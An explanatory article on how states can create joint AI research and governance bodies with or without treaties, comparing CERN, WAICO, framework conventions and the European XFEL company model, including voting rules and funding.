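# Legal structures for international AI research and governance institutions without treaties

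## How states can set up a joint body with or without a treaty

Governments often want to run projects together that none of them can afford alone, such as particle accelerators or satellite launches. For this they usually need a joint body, an organisation that can hold the money, sign contracts, employ staff and answer to every government that pays. The traditional way to create one is a treaty, a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. But governments can also register a company together and hold its shares, found a nonprofit, or use a type of body that European Union law already provides. They can also sign contracts with one another without creating a new organisation.

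Within five months of 2026, governments took both routes for joint bodies on artificial intelligence, with and without a treaty. On 16 July, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report from China's state news agency. On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. They plan to build a laboratory using public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement.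 Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes a nonprofit laboratory with €800 million in private commitments over five years.

Supporters of the different legal forms disagree mainly about speed, money, how much power the host country keeps, and whether a body without a treaty could ever oversee AI developers or the states themselves. Understanding these disputes requires some legal background.

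### What makes an agreement a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since January 1980, sets out the rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as an international agreement between states, in written form and governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". As the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains, a document's title does not normally determine whether it is a treaty. A charter, a convention, a protocol and an exchange of diplomatic notes are all treaties if the parties are states (or international organisations with the power to make treaties), if they put the agreement in writing and intend it to create legal rights and duties, and if international law governs the result. Both terms are therefore correct for the Shanghai document, which Xinhua calls an agreement and *World AI Cooperation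 Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls a treaty.

The condition about governing law separates a treaty from a contract. Two governments can sign a contract for computing time and choose French law to govern it. The contract binds them, and a French court may be able to enforce it, but it is not a treaty.

A large treaty usually goes through several stages before it binds anyone. Negotiators adopt a text, and government representatives sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind the state to its terms, but the state must in good faith avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The government then seeks whatever approval its constitution requires and gets any necessary legislation passed. After that it ratifies the treaty, which is the formal act of consent, normally by handing a document to the treaty's official keeper. The treaty enters into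 force once enough states have ratified it. The text typically fixes the number and sometimes requires that particular kinds of state be among them. If the text sets no rule, every negotiating state must consent by default.

Not every treaty has to be ratified before it takes effect. States can agree that signature alone will bind them, as they do for most routine two-party treaties, or apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The United Nations Treaty Collection notes that governments often choose an exchange of notes because it is quick, and sometimes because it avoids the need for a legislature's approval. Parliaments' power over ratification also varies. According to the UK Parliament's guide to procedure, its members have 21 days to oppose ratification, but the government does not have to find time for a debate or a vote.

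The word "treaty" has a narrower meaning in US domestic law than in international law, a difference that Kirgis (1997) explains in *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. In US law it means only an agreement that the Senate has approved by a two-thirds majority and the president has then ratified. An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the president concludes without that Senate vote, relying on an ordinary act of Congress, an earlier treaty, or the president's own constitutional powers. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023) cites estimates that executive agreements, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, make up more than 90% of US international agreements. Because they bind the United States under international law, they are treaties in the international sense, which is the sense that matters here.

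An American official who proposes an AI body "without a treaty" may mean only that the Senate will not vote on it. Skipping that vote carries some legal risk, because no US court has held that executive agreements can replace Senate-approved treaties in every case, and the courts have set no test for which agreements must go to the Senate.

A memorandum of understanding, which is less formal than a treaty, is a signed statement of what the parties intend to do, and they normally do not mean it to be legally binding. The Australian foreign ministry's *Australia's practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments* treats such memoranda as political commitments that create no legal rights or obligations and so fall outside the treaty-making process. They therefore receive less scrutiny. Britain used a memorandum in 2022 to arrange to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, and the UK Parliament's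 *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Rwanda* pointed out that Parliament's formal procedure for examining treaties therefore did not apply.

Here too, a document's label is only a hint of whether it is binding. The United Nations guide lists memoranda of understanding among binding instruments, and the UN concludes them with member states to organise peacekeeping operations. Whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intent, which lawyers try to make clear in the wording. Hill (2024), a treaty lawyer who advises the British foreign ministry, told a workshop in Vienna that states "agree" to "articles" in a treaty but "accept" or "decide" on "paragraphs" in a non-binding text. A non-binding document can still carry moral and political weight, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but a partner cannot enforce it in court.

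### What a treaty adds, and what national law already offers

A treaty organisation is a body created by a treaty, with states as members and its own legal standing under international law. It gains legal personality, the capacity to own property, sign contracts, employ people and go to court in its own name. It can have this personality in the national law of all its members and also internationally, which lets it make treaties, for instance with its host country. It usually also receives immunities, meaning exemptions from a country's courts, taxes or searches, though these vary widely between organisations.

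The larger difference is that a treaty can oblige member states to pay a fixed share of the budget, admit inspectors or change their laws. A newly elected government is bound by those obligations until it lawfully withdraws, and under the Vienna Convention it cannot use domestic law to justify breaking them.

Legal personality is far simpler to obtain under national law. Once the founders have registered a company or an association, it can open a bank account, buy chips and sue a supplier. National law also supplies rules on accounts, directors' duties, employment and insolvency, which courts apply every day. Registration does not automatically give the body immunity, or bind governments to anything beyond what the founders promise one another. The founder is often a research agency, whose promise does not commit the state as a whole.

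The table sets out the main forms. The entries describe the usual case, and actual bodies depart from it in many details.

| Form | Founding act | Members | Governing law | Who can change the rules | Usual funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | A treaty, normally with ratification | States, sometimes other international organisations | International law and the founding treaty | Member states, by the treaty's amendment procedure; if it has none, all parties must consent | Contributions from members, in cash or in kind |
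| State-owned company | Articles of association registered in one country, often with an agreement between governments | Several states, or their ministries and research agencies, as shareholders | Company law of the country of registration | Shareholders, by the majorities in the law and the articles; governments, for anything their agreement fixes | Share capital, yearly shareholder contributions, sometimes sales |
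| Nonprofit company, association or foundation | Statutes under one country's law | States, universities, firms or charities; a foundation has founders and a board but usually no members | National law on nonprofits | The members; in a foundation, the board, within limits that the founders and the law set | Grants, donations, membership fees |
| Joint undertaking | An EU regulation under Article 187 of the EU's founding treaty | The EU, participating states, often industry associations | EU law | The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments | The EU budget, with matching money or equipment from states and industry |
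| Joint programme | Contracts or memoranda | Governments, agencies or laboratories as partners | Whatever law the contracts name; none for a non-binding memorandum | The partners, normally by common consent | Each partner pays for its own part |
| Shares in an existing company | A purchase of shares, usually with a shareholders' agreement | States alongside private shareholders | Company law of the country of registration | Shareholders by majority; a large enough minority can block major changes | The purchase price, then the company's revenue and other investors |

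Whether states set up a joint body "without a treaty" is a matter of degree. Many state-owned companies rest on an agreement between governments that is a treaty. European XFEL, an X-ray laser laboratory near Hamburg, is a German limited-liability company, but the governments behind it also signed an international convention about it in 2009. An EU regulation can set up a research body called a joint undertaking without a new treaty, but only because the member states have already ratified the treaty that authorises it.

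The choice of structure therefore depends on what a government is trying to avoid. A government that wants to avoid a vote in the legislature may need only an executive agreement or an exchange of notes, though both are treaties. One that doesn't want a new international bureaucracy with its own immunities can sign a short agreement with other governments and set up an ordinary company under it. Governments avoid a new treaty altogether only if the body rests entirely on private-law documents, existing EU law or non-binding memoranda.

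### Why the question arises for AI

The fullest recent argument for building AI jointly is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a November memo with 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It addresses what it calls bridge powers, countries that have researchers, data and computers, but not on the scale needed to keep up with the most capable general-purpose models. The memo argues that if these countries rely on American or Chinese systems, the supplier can restrict access, copy sensitive data or raise the price, but if they hold back from using those systems, they fall behind economically and militarily.

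According to the memo, the United States controlled about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in October 2025, China 15% and the EU 5%. The memo's figures for that month, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, are 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China, and 79,000 for the other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies combined, about a fourteenth of the American total.

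To project the cost of training, the one-off computation that produces a model, Abecassis and colleagues start from an estimated $480 million for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. They assume that training costs keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they did from 2016 to 2024. For the computing cluster, they start from $3 billion and assume 1.9-fold annual growth.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
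|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run, $ billion | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster, $ billion | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These figures are extrapolations, and the memo includes a warning about the method's reliability. They exclude salaries and cover only one training run or cluster, whereas a leading laboratory may pay for several in a year. Other forecasts cited in the memo are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the memo's figure for that year. Higher costs would strengthen the argument that no mid-sized country can manage alone, but would also make it less likely that a group of them could.

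The case for pooling is that states can split the cost of training a model, which is the same however many people later use it. Sharing saves little on running the model, because that cost grows with the number of users. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a short companion article, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Ten equal partners would each pay $660 million towards the $6.6 billion training run projected for 2028. Each would still pay for its own use at home and would keep control of that use.

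One objection is that countries could download open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Abecassis and colleagues concede that open models may be enough for many commercial purposes, but reply that licences can forbid important uses (Meta's Llama licence rules out most military ones) and that governments may stop the release of the strongest models on security grounds. How much this matters depends on how far open models trail closed ones. The memo is inconsistent about this lag, giving it as more than six months in one place and three months in another.

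The supply side of the argument also looks weaker than the memo suggests. It depends on Europe having five "gigafactories", AI data centres with more than 100,000 chips each, by 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU opened its call for these centres, by then seven, only at the end of July 2026. Most of the chips would still have to come from American companies. The memo also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties outside the United States and China, but that count includes anyone born elsewhere, even if they have since settled in California.

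The memo deliberately leaves the choice of legal form to the founding members. Its requirements include a few core sites, costs and benefits shared in proportion, contributions in equipment as well as cash, and managers who can act quickly under the oversight of member states. Its precedents have different legal forms. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a treaty organisation, Airbus is a company, and the Human Genome Project was a joint programme. The need for quick decisions favours a company, but governments usually want binding commitments from other governments for something like guaranteed access to the models, even in a crisis.

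### Three different tasks

The choice of legal form also depends on what the body is for. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI institutions, sorts them into seven models by function, from building scientific consensus to responding to emergencies. Three tasks matter most for the choice of legal form.

Shared infrastructure means building and running data centres and dividing up the computing time. The body has to own or lease property, buy hardware, sign long electricity contracts and apply a rule for who gets how many hours. These are ordinary business activities that a company under national law can carry out.

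Joint research requires more, because the body must compete with private laboratories for scientists, decide which models to train, and settle who owns the results and who may see them. The last of these is harder in AI than in physics. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading AI laboratories protect their work mainly as trade secrets, not patents, so the partners have to agree on secrecy as well as licences. Contracts can cover this, provided the partners trust one another to keep them.

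Oversight means setting rules for AI developers or states and checking that they comply. A body can enter someone else's data centre only if the developer consents, the law of the country where the developer operates allows it, or states have accepted an obligation towards one another to permit it. Owning computers and employing experts does not give it that right. Without any of these legal bases, a loose grouping such as the G7 can discuss standards but cannot inspect data centres.

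A single institution can take on more than one task. The review cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and also checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The two bodies of 2026 have narrower aims. EFAI is to do research using pooled computers, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports more than €1 billion in initial funding and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. According to Xinhua's summary, WAICO's founding agreement commits the organisation to promoting cooperation and global governance, which does not amount to a power to inspect.

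## The case for a treaty organisation

Supporters of a treaty organisation for AI argue mainly that a treaty keeps its members bound after a change of government. That commitment should give a joint laboratory reliable annual funding and enough independence to resist pressure from any one government or company. It also means that states in a body overseeing AI have duties to one another. The usual model for the laboratory is CERN, which twelve European countries established by treaty in 1954.

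### How CERN's convention works

According to Hoos and Irgens, who lead a network of European AI laboratories, scientists were leaving Europe for the United States after the Second World War, and no European country could match the American or Soviet programmes alone. CERN's founders therefore pooled their resources under a convention. European AI researchers recognise the problem those founders faced.

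The convention puts a council of the member states in charge. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, explains that each state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientific interests, but has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority. Germany pays far more than Portugal but has no more votes, and it cannot veto a decision that most of the others support.

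The council sets the budget and the programme, while a separate Scientific Policy Committee evaluates experiments. Each member's contribution depends on its national income, and the members review the shares every three years, as the international lawyer Jianyun Huang notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). The treaty makes funding stable because a government that loses a vote on the budget still owes its share, though it can leave by giving written notice.

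CERN also has the privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation. Chatham House argues that these, together with direct contributions from governments, insulate it from political pressure more than even national laboratories can be. It also credits the council with protecting CERN against the actions of individual states, citing its suspension of Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the suspension was itself a political decision, and an AI laboratory would probably face more such decisions because its results would have military uses.

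### CAIRNE's "CERN for AI"

Hoos and Irgens, chair and deputy chair of the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CAIRNE), say that thousands of European AI researchers have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years. CAIRNE has identified six features that it thinks made CERN successful. The left-hand column below lists them, and the right-hand column gives an assessment of how far each depends on a treaty.

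| Feature of CERN, according to CAIRNE | Does it need a treaty? |
|---|---|
| An international treaty gives it political legitimacy and financial stability | Yes |
| It is independent of industry, single countries and bodies such as the European Commission, and takes only public money | Partly. Immunities need a treaty or a host country's law, but any founding document can forbid private money |
| Each country appoints a scientific and a political delegate | No |
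| Its funding is large and lasts for decades, because the treaty binds the members | Largely. A contract can bind the partners, but usually for a fixed term |
| It concentrates people, money and equipment in one place | No |
| Researchers come from all over Europe for a time and take what they learn home | No |

A treaty therefore matters most for long-term funding and independence. A company's founders could copy the paired delegates and the single site in its articles, but they would find it harder to reproduce a government's legal duty to keep paying through several changes of minister.

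In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has since used the comparison for its gigafactories and for AI for Science. The gigafactories are spread across Europe, and AI for Science is largely a set of calls for proposals, open over the next few years, under Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. In their article, Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words", because neither initiative has a treaty, a single home or independence from the Commission. They want a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found an actual CERN for AI.

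They are right about the label, but it is harder to show from CERN's success alone that AI needs a treaty organisation. CERN had some advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. It does fundamental physics, where no company was competing with it. Chatham House considers a CERN-like body that would mainly study AI safety, which it says would probably not control the most capable models. The body would depend for information about those models on commercial laboratories, which will want to keep their data and designs private. A treaty among European states would not change that unless the members also passed laws requiring developers to share.

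The public funding that CAIRNE insists on would also be expensive for governments. Abecassis and colleagues expect a leading computing cluster to cost more than $20 billion in 2028, and under CERN's rules governments would have to pay all of it. Big scientific projects also tend to overrun. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers spent a decade designing and building CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Chatham House partly answers the concern about speed by noting that AI chips and servers are modular. A laboratory can start with some of them and add more, whereas a collider can't be used until it is complete.

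### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO, the one treaty organisation that governments are now building for AI, has little in common with CERN. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing a year later.

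The first 29 signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. None of the countries named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the EU.

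The agreement does not yet appear to be in force. It needs three ratifications, and China was the first to ratify. Its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), and three days later the foreign ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

The most detailed account of the text comes from Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece. The agreement creates only two organs: a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat. The Council elects its chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution" and can set up further bodies as needed. Any state may apply to join without meeting any criteria, and the Council approves applications. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and settle its unpaid contributions.

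The Council first tries to reach consensus, meaning that no member objects. If every effort fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision against the other eight. One hostile government therefore cannot block the Council indefinitely, which answers part of the usual complaint about consensus. The drawback is that fewer than half of the members could decide for all of them.

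Magliveras worries more about the low threshold for entry into force. If only three states ratified, two would form a quorum, and he warns that a single vote could then carry a decision. That would happen only if the other state present abstained, because if both voted, they would have to agree. Even so, WAICO could begin work as an arrangement between two or three governments, and he thinks its future would be in doubt if the others did not follow.

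WAICO's funding rules also differ from CERN's. Members will pay yearly contributions on a scale that the Council has yet to agree. The Council will start from the contribution classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations, provided the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes, and it may earn revenue from joint projects. CAIRNE would object to the corporate money. States have also signed without knowing what they will owe, which matters more to anyone who wants a treaty for the sake of stable funding.

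WAICO's powers are modest. Magliveras lists functions such as matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, training, aligning national strategies and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The agreement limits all of these to civilian AI. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without another treaty, but nothing on his list obliges a member to accept them.

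WAICO is better evidence that states can still found a treaty organisation than that a treaty secures strong commitments. Governments went from proposal to signature in only a year, perhaps mainly because the agreement commits them to so little.

### Starting with a framework and adding protocols

Lawyers who want a treaty with stronger duties have a method for reaching one in stages. States first conclude a framework convention, a treaty left deliberately incomplete, and then add the details in further treaties called protocols. The best-known example is the UN's climate convention of 1992. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a 2024 chapter by Villalobos and Maas on how this could work for AI, explains that such a convention usually states the aims of the whole system, places broad duties on members, and creates a regular conference of the members, with a secretariat, to negotiate the protocols.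 The duties, such as taking measures against a certain risk, are binding even while they are vague. Normally only states that have joined the convention can join a protocol.

A framework treaty is politically attractive because states can agree on broad duties before they agree on details. It also lets them act under uncertainty. When a technology is new, nobody knows which rules it needs, and by the time its effects are clear it is hard to control. Multilateral treaties are very difficult to amend, so a detailed AI treaty negotiated in a hurry could lock in poor rules for decades. Under a framework, governments can leave questions they don't yet understand to later protocols, and an ambitious country can go beyond the minimum at home in the meantime.

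Huang proposes the same design in his Völkerrechtsblog article. He also calls the organisation WAICO, but his version would set and monitor binding safety standards, which the signed agreement does not provide for. He thinks credible enforcement requires treaty authority, and his model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors visit sites, check the design of facilities and take environmental samples, and additional protocols allow closer scrutiny where the risk is greater. Huang concedes that the agency's statute took years to conclude and that its members' differing interests often produce deadlock. He proposes to address both problems with protocols, which would let members add obligations as they reach agreement. He would also place shared computing and the testing of frontier models in separate subsidiary bodies, each with its own protocol and voting rules, so that a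 dispute over one need not stop work on the other.

The record of earlier protocols is mixed. Villalobos and Maas counted the years between each convention's entry into force and that of the agreements that followed:

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Gap between entries into force |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
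| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

Ten years is too long for AI. The legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, whose work the chapter cites, argues that the delays occur because states tend to choose a framework when they are already at a stalemate, and they have still not resolved it when they turn to the protocols. Meanwhile, some governments treat the framework's vague minimum requirements as all they have to do.

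Because of these objections, Villalobos and Maas reject the ordinary framework convention. They recommend a hybrid, with precise duties and immediate verification where states already agree, and broad duties elsewhere. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste took this approach, regulating the movement of waste in detail and leaving liability for damage to a later protocol. For AI, they would also have the treaty list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. They would reward compliance, for example by making access to other members' markets depend on meeting international standards for managing risk.

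The chapter's argument is weakest on how much states already agree. It cites UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that some systems should be banned outright. Governments can vote for such resolutions without accepting any particular test or inspector. The chapter also suggests immediate bans on, among other things, highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, but in late 2026 companies are selling AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Such a ban would now have to be negotiated against a large industry, so it is unlikely to be an easy first step.

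### Rival blocs

Villalobos and Maas also foresaw that there might be two AI treaties. The United States and its allies would agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their lead, and China would gather countries that felt left out around a treaty that stressed sharing the benefits. WAICO fits the second half of that forecast fairly well. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* interprets WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative with 24 signatories to secure supplies of semiconductors and critical minerals. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among its members and then coordinate their positions at the United Nations.

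Magliveras is less troubled by this. In his view, WAICO's promoters are mainly interested in Asia, Africa and perhaps Latin America, and they are filling a gap left by the UN, because none of its current AI initiatives can lead to binding law. He still thinks the rules for AI have to be global, and an organisation that Western states do not join cannot provide them.

Supporters reply that a framework convention could include both blocs, with broad duties on safety for one and on sharing benefits for the other. Villalobos and Maas cite the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states concluded during the Cold War. The precedent is awkward because they also use that convention to illustrate how weakly framework conventions tend to be enforced.

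Rivalry between the United States and China weakens the case for a treaty laboratory much less than the case for oversight by treaty. CERN's founders didn't need the superpowers to join, since part of their purpose was to keep up with them, and a group of mid-sized countries could found an AI laboratory by treaty on the same basis. But most of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and an oversight treaty would give inspectors no right to enter data centres in whichever of the two stayed out.

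## The case for a company owned by several states

When governments own a company together, their voting power usually depends on how much they pay, whereas at CERN each state has one vote. A company therefore appeals to a country that expects to bear most of the cost of an AI laboratory. Supporters of the company model also argue that having to sell a product gives managers a clearer aim than they would have in a research consortium.

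European XFEL shows in detail how such a company works. Public bodies from eleven countries own it, and it runs a 3.4-kilometre underground facility near Hamburg whose X-ray flashes let scientists film chemical reactions. It is a nonprofit company, meaning it may not distribute profits, but a commercial company owned by states would need similar rules on shares, votes and budgets.

### Founding the company

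The founders first write the articles of association, which fix the company's name, seat, purpose and share capital. The articles also set the majority needed for each kind of decision. The founders sign them (in Germany, before a notary), pay in the capital and enter the company in a public register. Many founders also sign a shareholders' agreement, a private contract on matters such as future payments, the sale of shares and what happens if the owners cannot agree.

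European XFEL began in 2004 with a memorandum of understanding among eight European governments. Five more, including China and Russia, joined the next year, though China did not become an owner. A joint team then worked on the technical design and the legal texts. On 28 September 2009 DESY, a German national laboratory in Hamburg, founded the company as its only shareholder, according to European XFEL's annual management report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*. Two months later, governments signed a convention with the company's full articles attached. Both texts appear in the *Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage* (2014), a notice in Germany's official gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt. Research bodies from the other countries took shares alongside DESY.

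The company is a GmbH, the usual German limited-liability company, whose owners risk only what they have agreed to put in. Its share capital is €25,000, the legal minimum. Its equity, meaning its assets minus its debts and certain grants, was much larger, at €793.9 million at the end of 2024, because the owners' contributions to construction, many of them in equipment and staff, went into a separate reserve. The share capital serves mainly to count votes, with one vote per euro, and each shareholder must hold at least 1%.

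DESY holds about 57% of the shares and Russia's Kurchatov Institute 26%. The remaining eleven shareholders come from Britain, Denmark, France, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Sweden and Switzerland. Most are research agencies, but Slovakia and Switzerland hold their shares directly as states. Spain has signed the convention and, at the end of 2024, still intended to become a shareholder.

Changing a company's articles can be slow too. According to European XFEL's *Public Corporate Governance Report 2024* (2025), the German register contains only a short version of the company's articles, which is the version that formally applies. The shareholders follow the long version unofficially. In 2010 they decided to revise the articles once construction was nearly complete, but the company describes such revisions as costly and laborious for everyone involved.

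### Who decides

The shareholders' assembly, called the Council, meets at least twice a year. Each country sends up to two delegates, who must cast all of its votes the same way. The articles in the Bundesgesetzblatt set three thresholds:

| Majority | What it requires | Decisions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% of the share capital, with no more than half of the countries voting against | Anything not listed below |
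| Qualified | 77% of the share capital, with no more than half of the countries voting against | Annual budget, scientific programme, appointing directors, rules for sharing out research time, moving shares between countries |
| Unanimous | 90% of the share capital, with nobody voting against | New shareholders, more share capital, changes to the articles, the formula for operating costs, intellectual property, dissolution |

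The percentages refer to the whole share capital, so a shareholder that abstains or stays away makes a majority harder to reach. Germany can block any decision, because the others hold only 43%. Russia can block the annual budget, because the budget needs 77% and the other shareholders together hold 74%. The convention doesn't explain the 77% threshold, but the other governments listed in it had pledged 75.9% of the construction money, so Russia would have had a veto from the start. That veto became much more awkward after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

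The other nine countries together hold about 17% of the shares, which is too little to block a budget. But a budget also fails if more than half of the countries vote against it. This rule protects small partners from a deal between the two largest, and it restores a little of CERN's principle of one vote per state.

### A worked example with five states

A joint AI company might have more evenly matched owners. Suppose that five states found one with €10 billion, and that major decisions need at least 75% of all votes. (German law similarly requires three quarters of the votes cast to change a GmbH's articles.)

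| State | Pays in | Votes | Votes left if it refuses | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €4 billion | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| B | €2 billion | 20% | 80% | No |
| C | €2 billion | 20% | 80% | No |
| D | €1 billion | 10% | 90% | No |
| E | €1 billion | 10% | 90% | No |

A blocking minority here is any group with more than 25% of the votes. A can block a decision alone. B and C can block together because they hold 40%, and either of them can block with D or E because each such pair holds 30%. D and E hold only 20% between them, so they cannot block. To pass a decision, A needs either both B and C, or one of them and both D and E.

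D and E would therefore each pay €1 billion and could still lose a vote on where to build the data centre or who may use the models first. Raising the threshold to 81% would let them block decisions together, but would also give B and C a veto each. European XFEL's condition on the number of countries would not help them, because two states out of five are not more than half. They would do better to ask for a short list of decisions that require unanimous consent, such as any change to members' access to the models in a crisis.

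The balance can also shift when the company needs more money, as an AI company soon would. If B, C, D and E doubled their stakes and A added nothing, the capital would grow to €16 billion and A's share would fall to exactly 25%. The other four could then pass major decisions without A. A could prevent this by voting against the new shares while it still held 40%, but then the company would not get the €6 billion. When costs rise quickly, the largest owner must keep investing, give up its veto or stop the company from growing.

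### Managers and secrets

European XFEL's Council appoints at least two managing directors, including a scientist and an administrator, for up to five years. They handle standard operations and need a Council decision for anything else. German companies often have a supervisory board between owners and managers, but at European XFEL the Council also does that job, advised by committees of outside experts.

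The German research ministry has more influence than the voting rules suggest. According to the company, the ministry plays a central role in choosing the directors and negotiating their contracts. It also requires the company to pay them under the system used at similar publicly funded German institutions. Supporters of an AI company want it to compete with private laboratories for talent, but registering it as a company would not make it competitive if its public owners insisted on public-sector pay. The founders would have to settle the question of pay in the articles or the shareholders' agreement.

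Keeping secrets could be harder still. Several of the institutes on European XFEL's Council compete with it scientifically, which the company considers unavoidable in international science. An AI company's owners might include rival national laboratories, whose delegates would see its plans. Under European XFEL's articles, the company owns what its staff invent but must license it free of charge to shareholders that ask to use it for research. With the same clause, an AI company might have to give its models to every owner that asked.

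The articles also require shareholders to keep confidential information secret, but national law can force them to disclose it. When Britain joined, it declared that its shareholder would not breach this rule if the country's Freedom of Information Act compelled disclosure, according to a list published by the German foreign ministry. An AI company owned by public bodies would need to check such laws in every member country before sharing sensitive information with its owners.

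### Paying, joining and leaving

The convention capped European XFEL's construction costs at €1,082 million in 2005 prices. The Council had to compare actual and forecast costs with the cap at least once a year and order savings if costs were at risk of exceeding it. Only a unanimous Council could raise the cap. The pledges listed in the convention totaled €1,036 million, including €580 million from Germany and €250 million from Russia. The governments therefore agreed to start with a smaller version of the facility and add to it as more money arrived.

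A similar cap would suit an AI data centre, which can also grow in stages. It would suit model training less well, because the cost of staying competitive depends on what rival laboratories spend. A company that needed every owner's consent to raise its spending limit could fall behind while one owner held out for concessions.

European XFEL divides its running costs using a formula that takes account of each country's shareholding and how much its scientists use the facility. Under the convention, scientists from a member country can use the facility only if their country's shareholder pays an appropriate part of these costs. The Council must also prevent a lasting and significant imbalance between what a country pays and how much it uses the facility. An AI company could divide computing time similarly. European XFEL can also carry money over from one year to the next. It has built up a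 reserve for future upgrades from unspent operating funds, but it needs the shareholders' approval to spend it.

A new country normally joins by buying shares from existing owners, but its government must also accede to the convention, which requires every other government's consent. The 2009 text lists a British pledge of €30 million, but Britain did not sign the accession documents until March 2018. European XFEL reported that the British research agency UKRI then became a shareholder with 2.1% of the company and full voting rights.

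The rules discourage owners from leaving. A shareholder that withdraws can claim only the face value of its shares, so one with a quarter of the company would get €6,250, even if it had paid hundreds of millions towards construction. The Council can also remove a shareholder that is more than three years behind with its contributions. That shareholder has no vote on its removal and also receives only the face value of its shares. Three years would be far too long for an AI laboratory to wait for a missing payment.

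The owners can wind the company up only if they all agree. They may take back no more than they put in, and anything left over goes to DESY or another publicly funded body. Commercial companies normally divide the surplus among their shareholders, so an AI company's founders would have to decide early whether they were making an investment or paying for a public service.

### What the convention adds

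European XFEL could have existed under its articles alone, and for two months it did, with one owner. The convention between governments adds several things that company law does not supply:

- Each government must give its shareholders the money for their contributions. Without this duty, a research agency could agree to a budget and then find that its finance ministry would not pay.
- No government could withdraw before 31 December 2026. After that, withdrawal can take effect only at the end of each five-year period, with three years' notice.
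- German law governs the company except where the convention provides otherwise.
- Governments can take disputes with one another to an arbitration tribunal, whose decisions bind them.
- Germany provides the land free of charge. It also pays for dismantling the facility beyond a sum equal to two years' operating costs.

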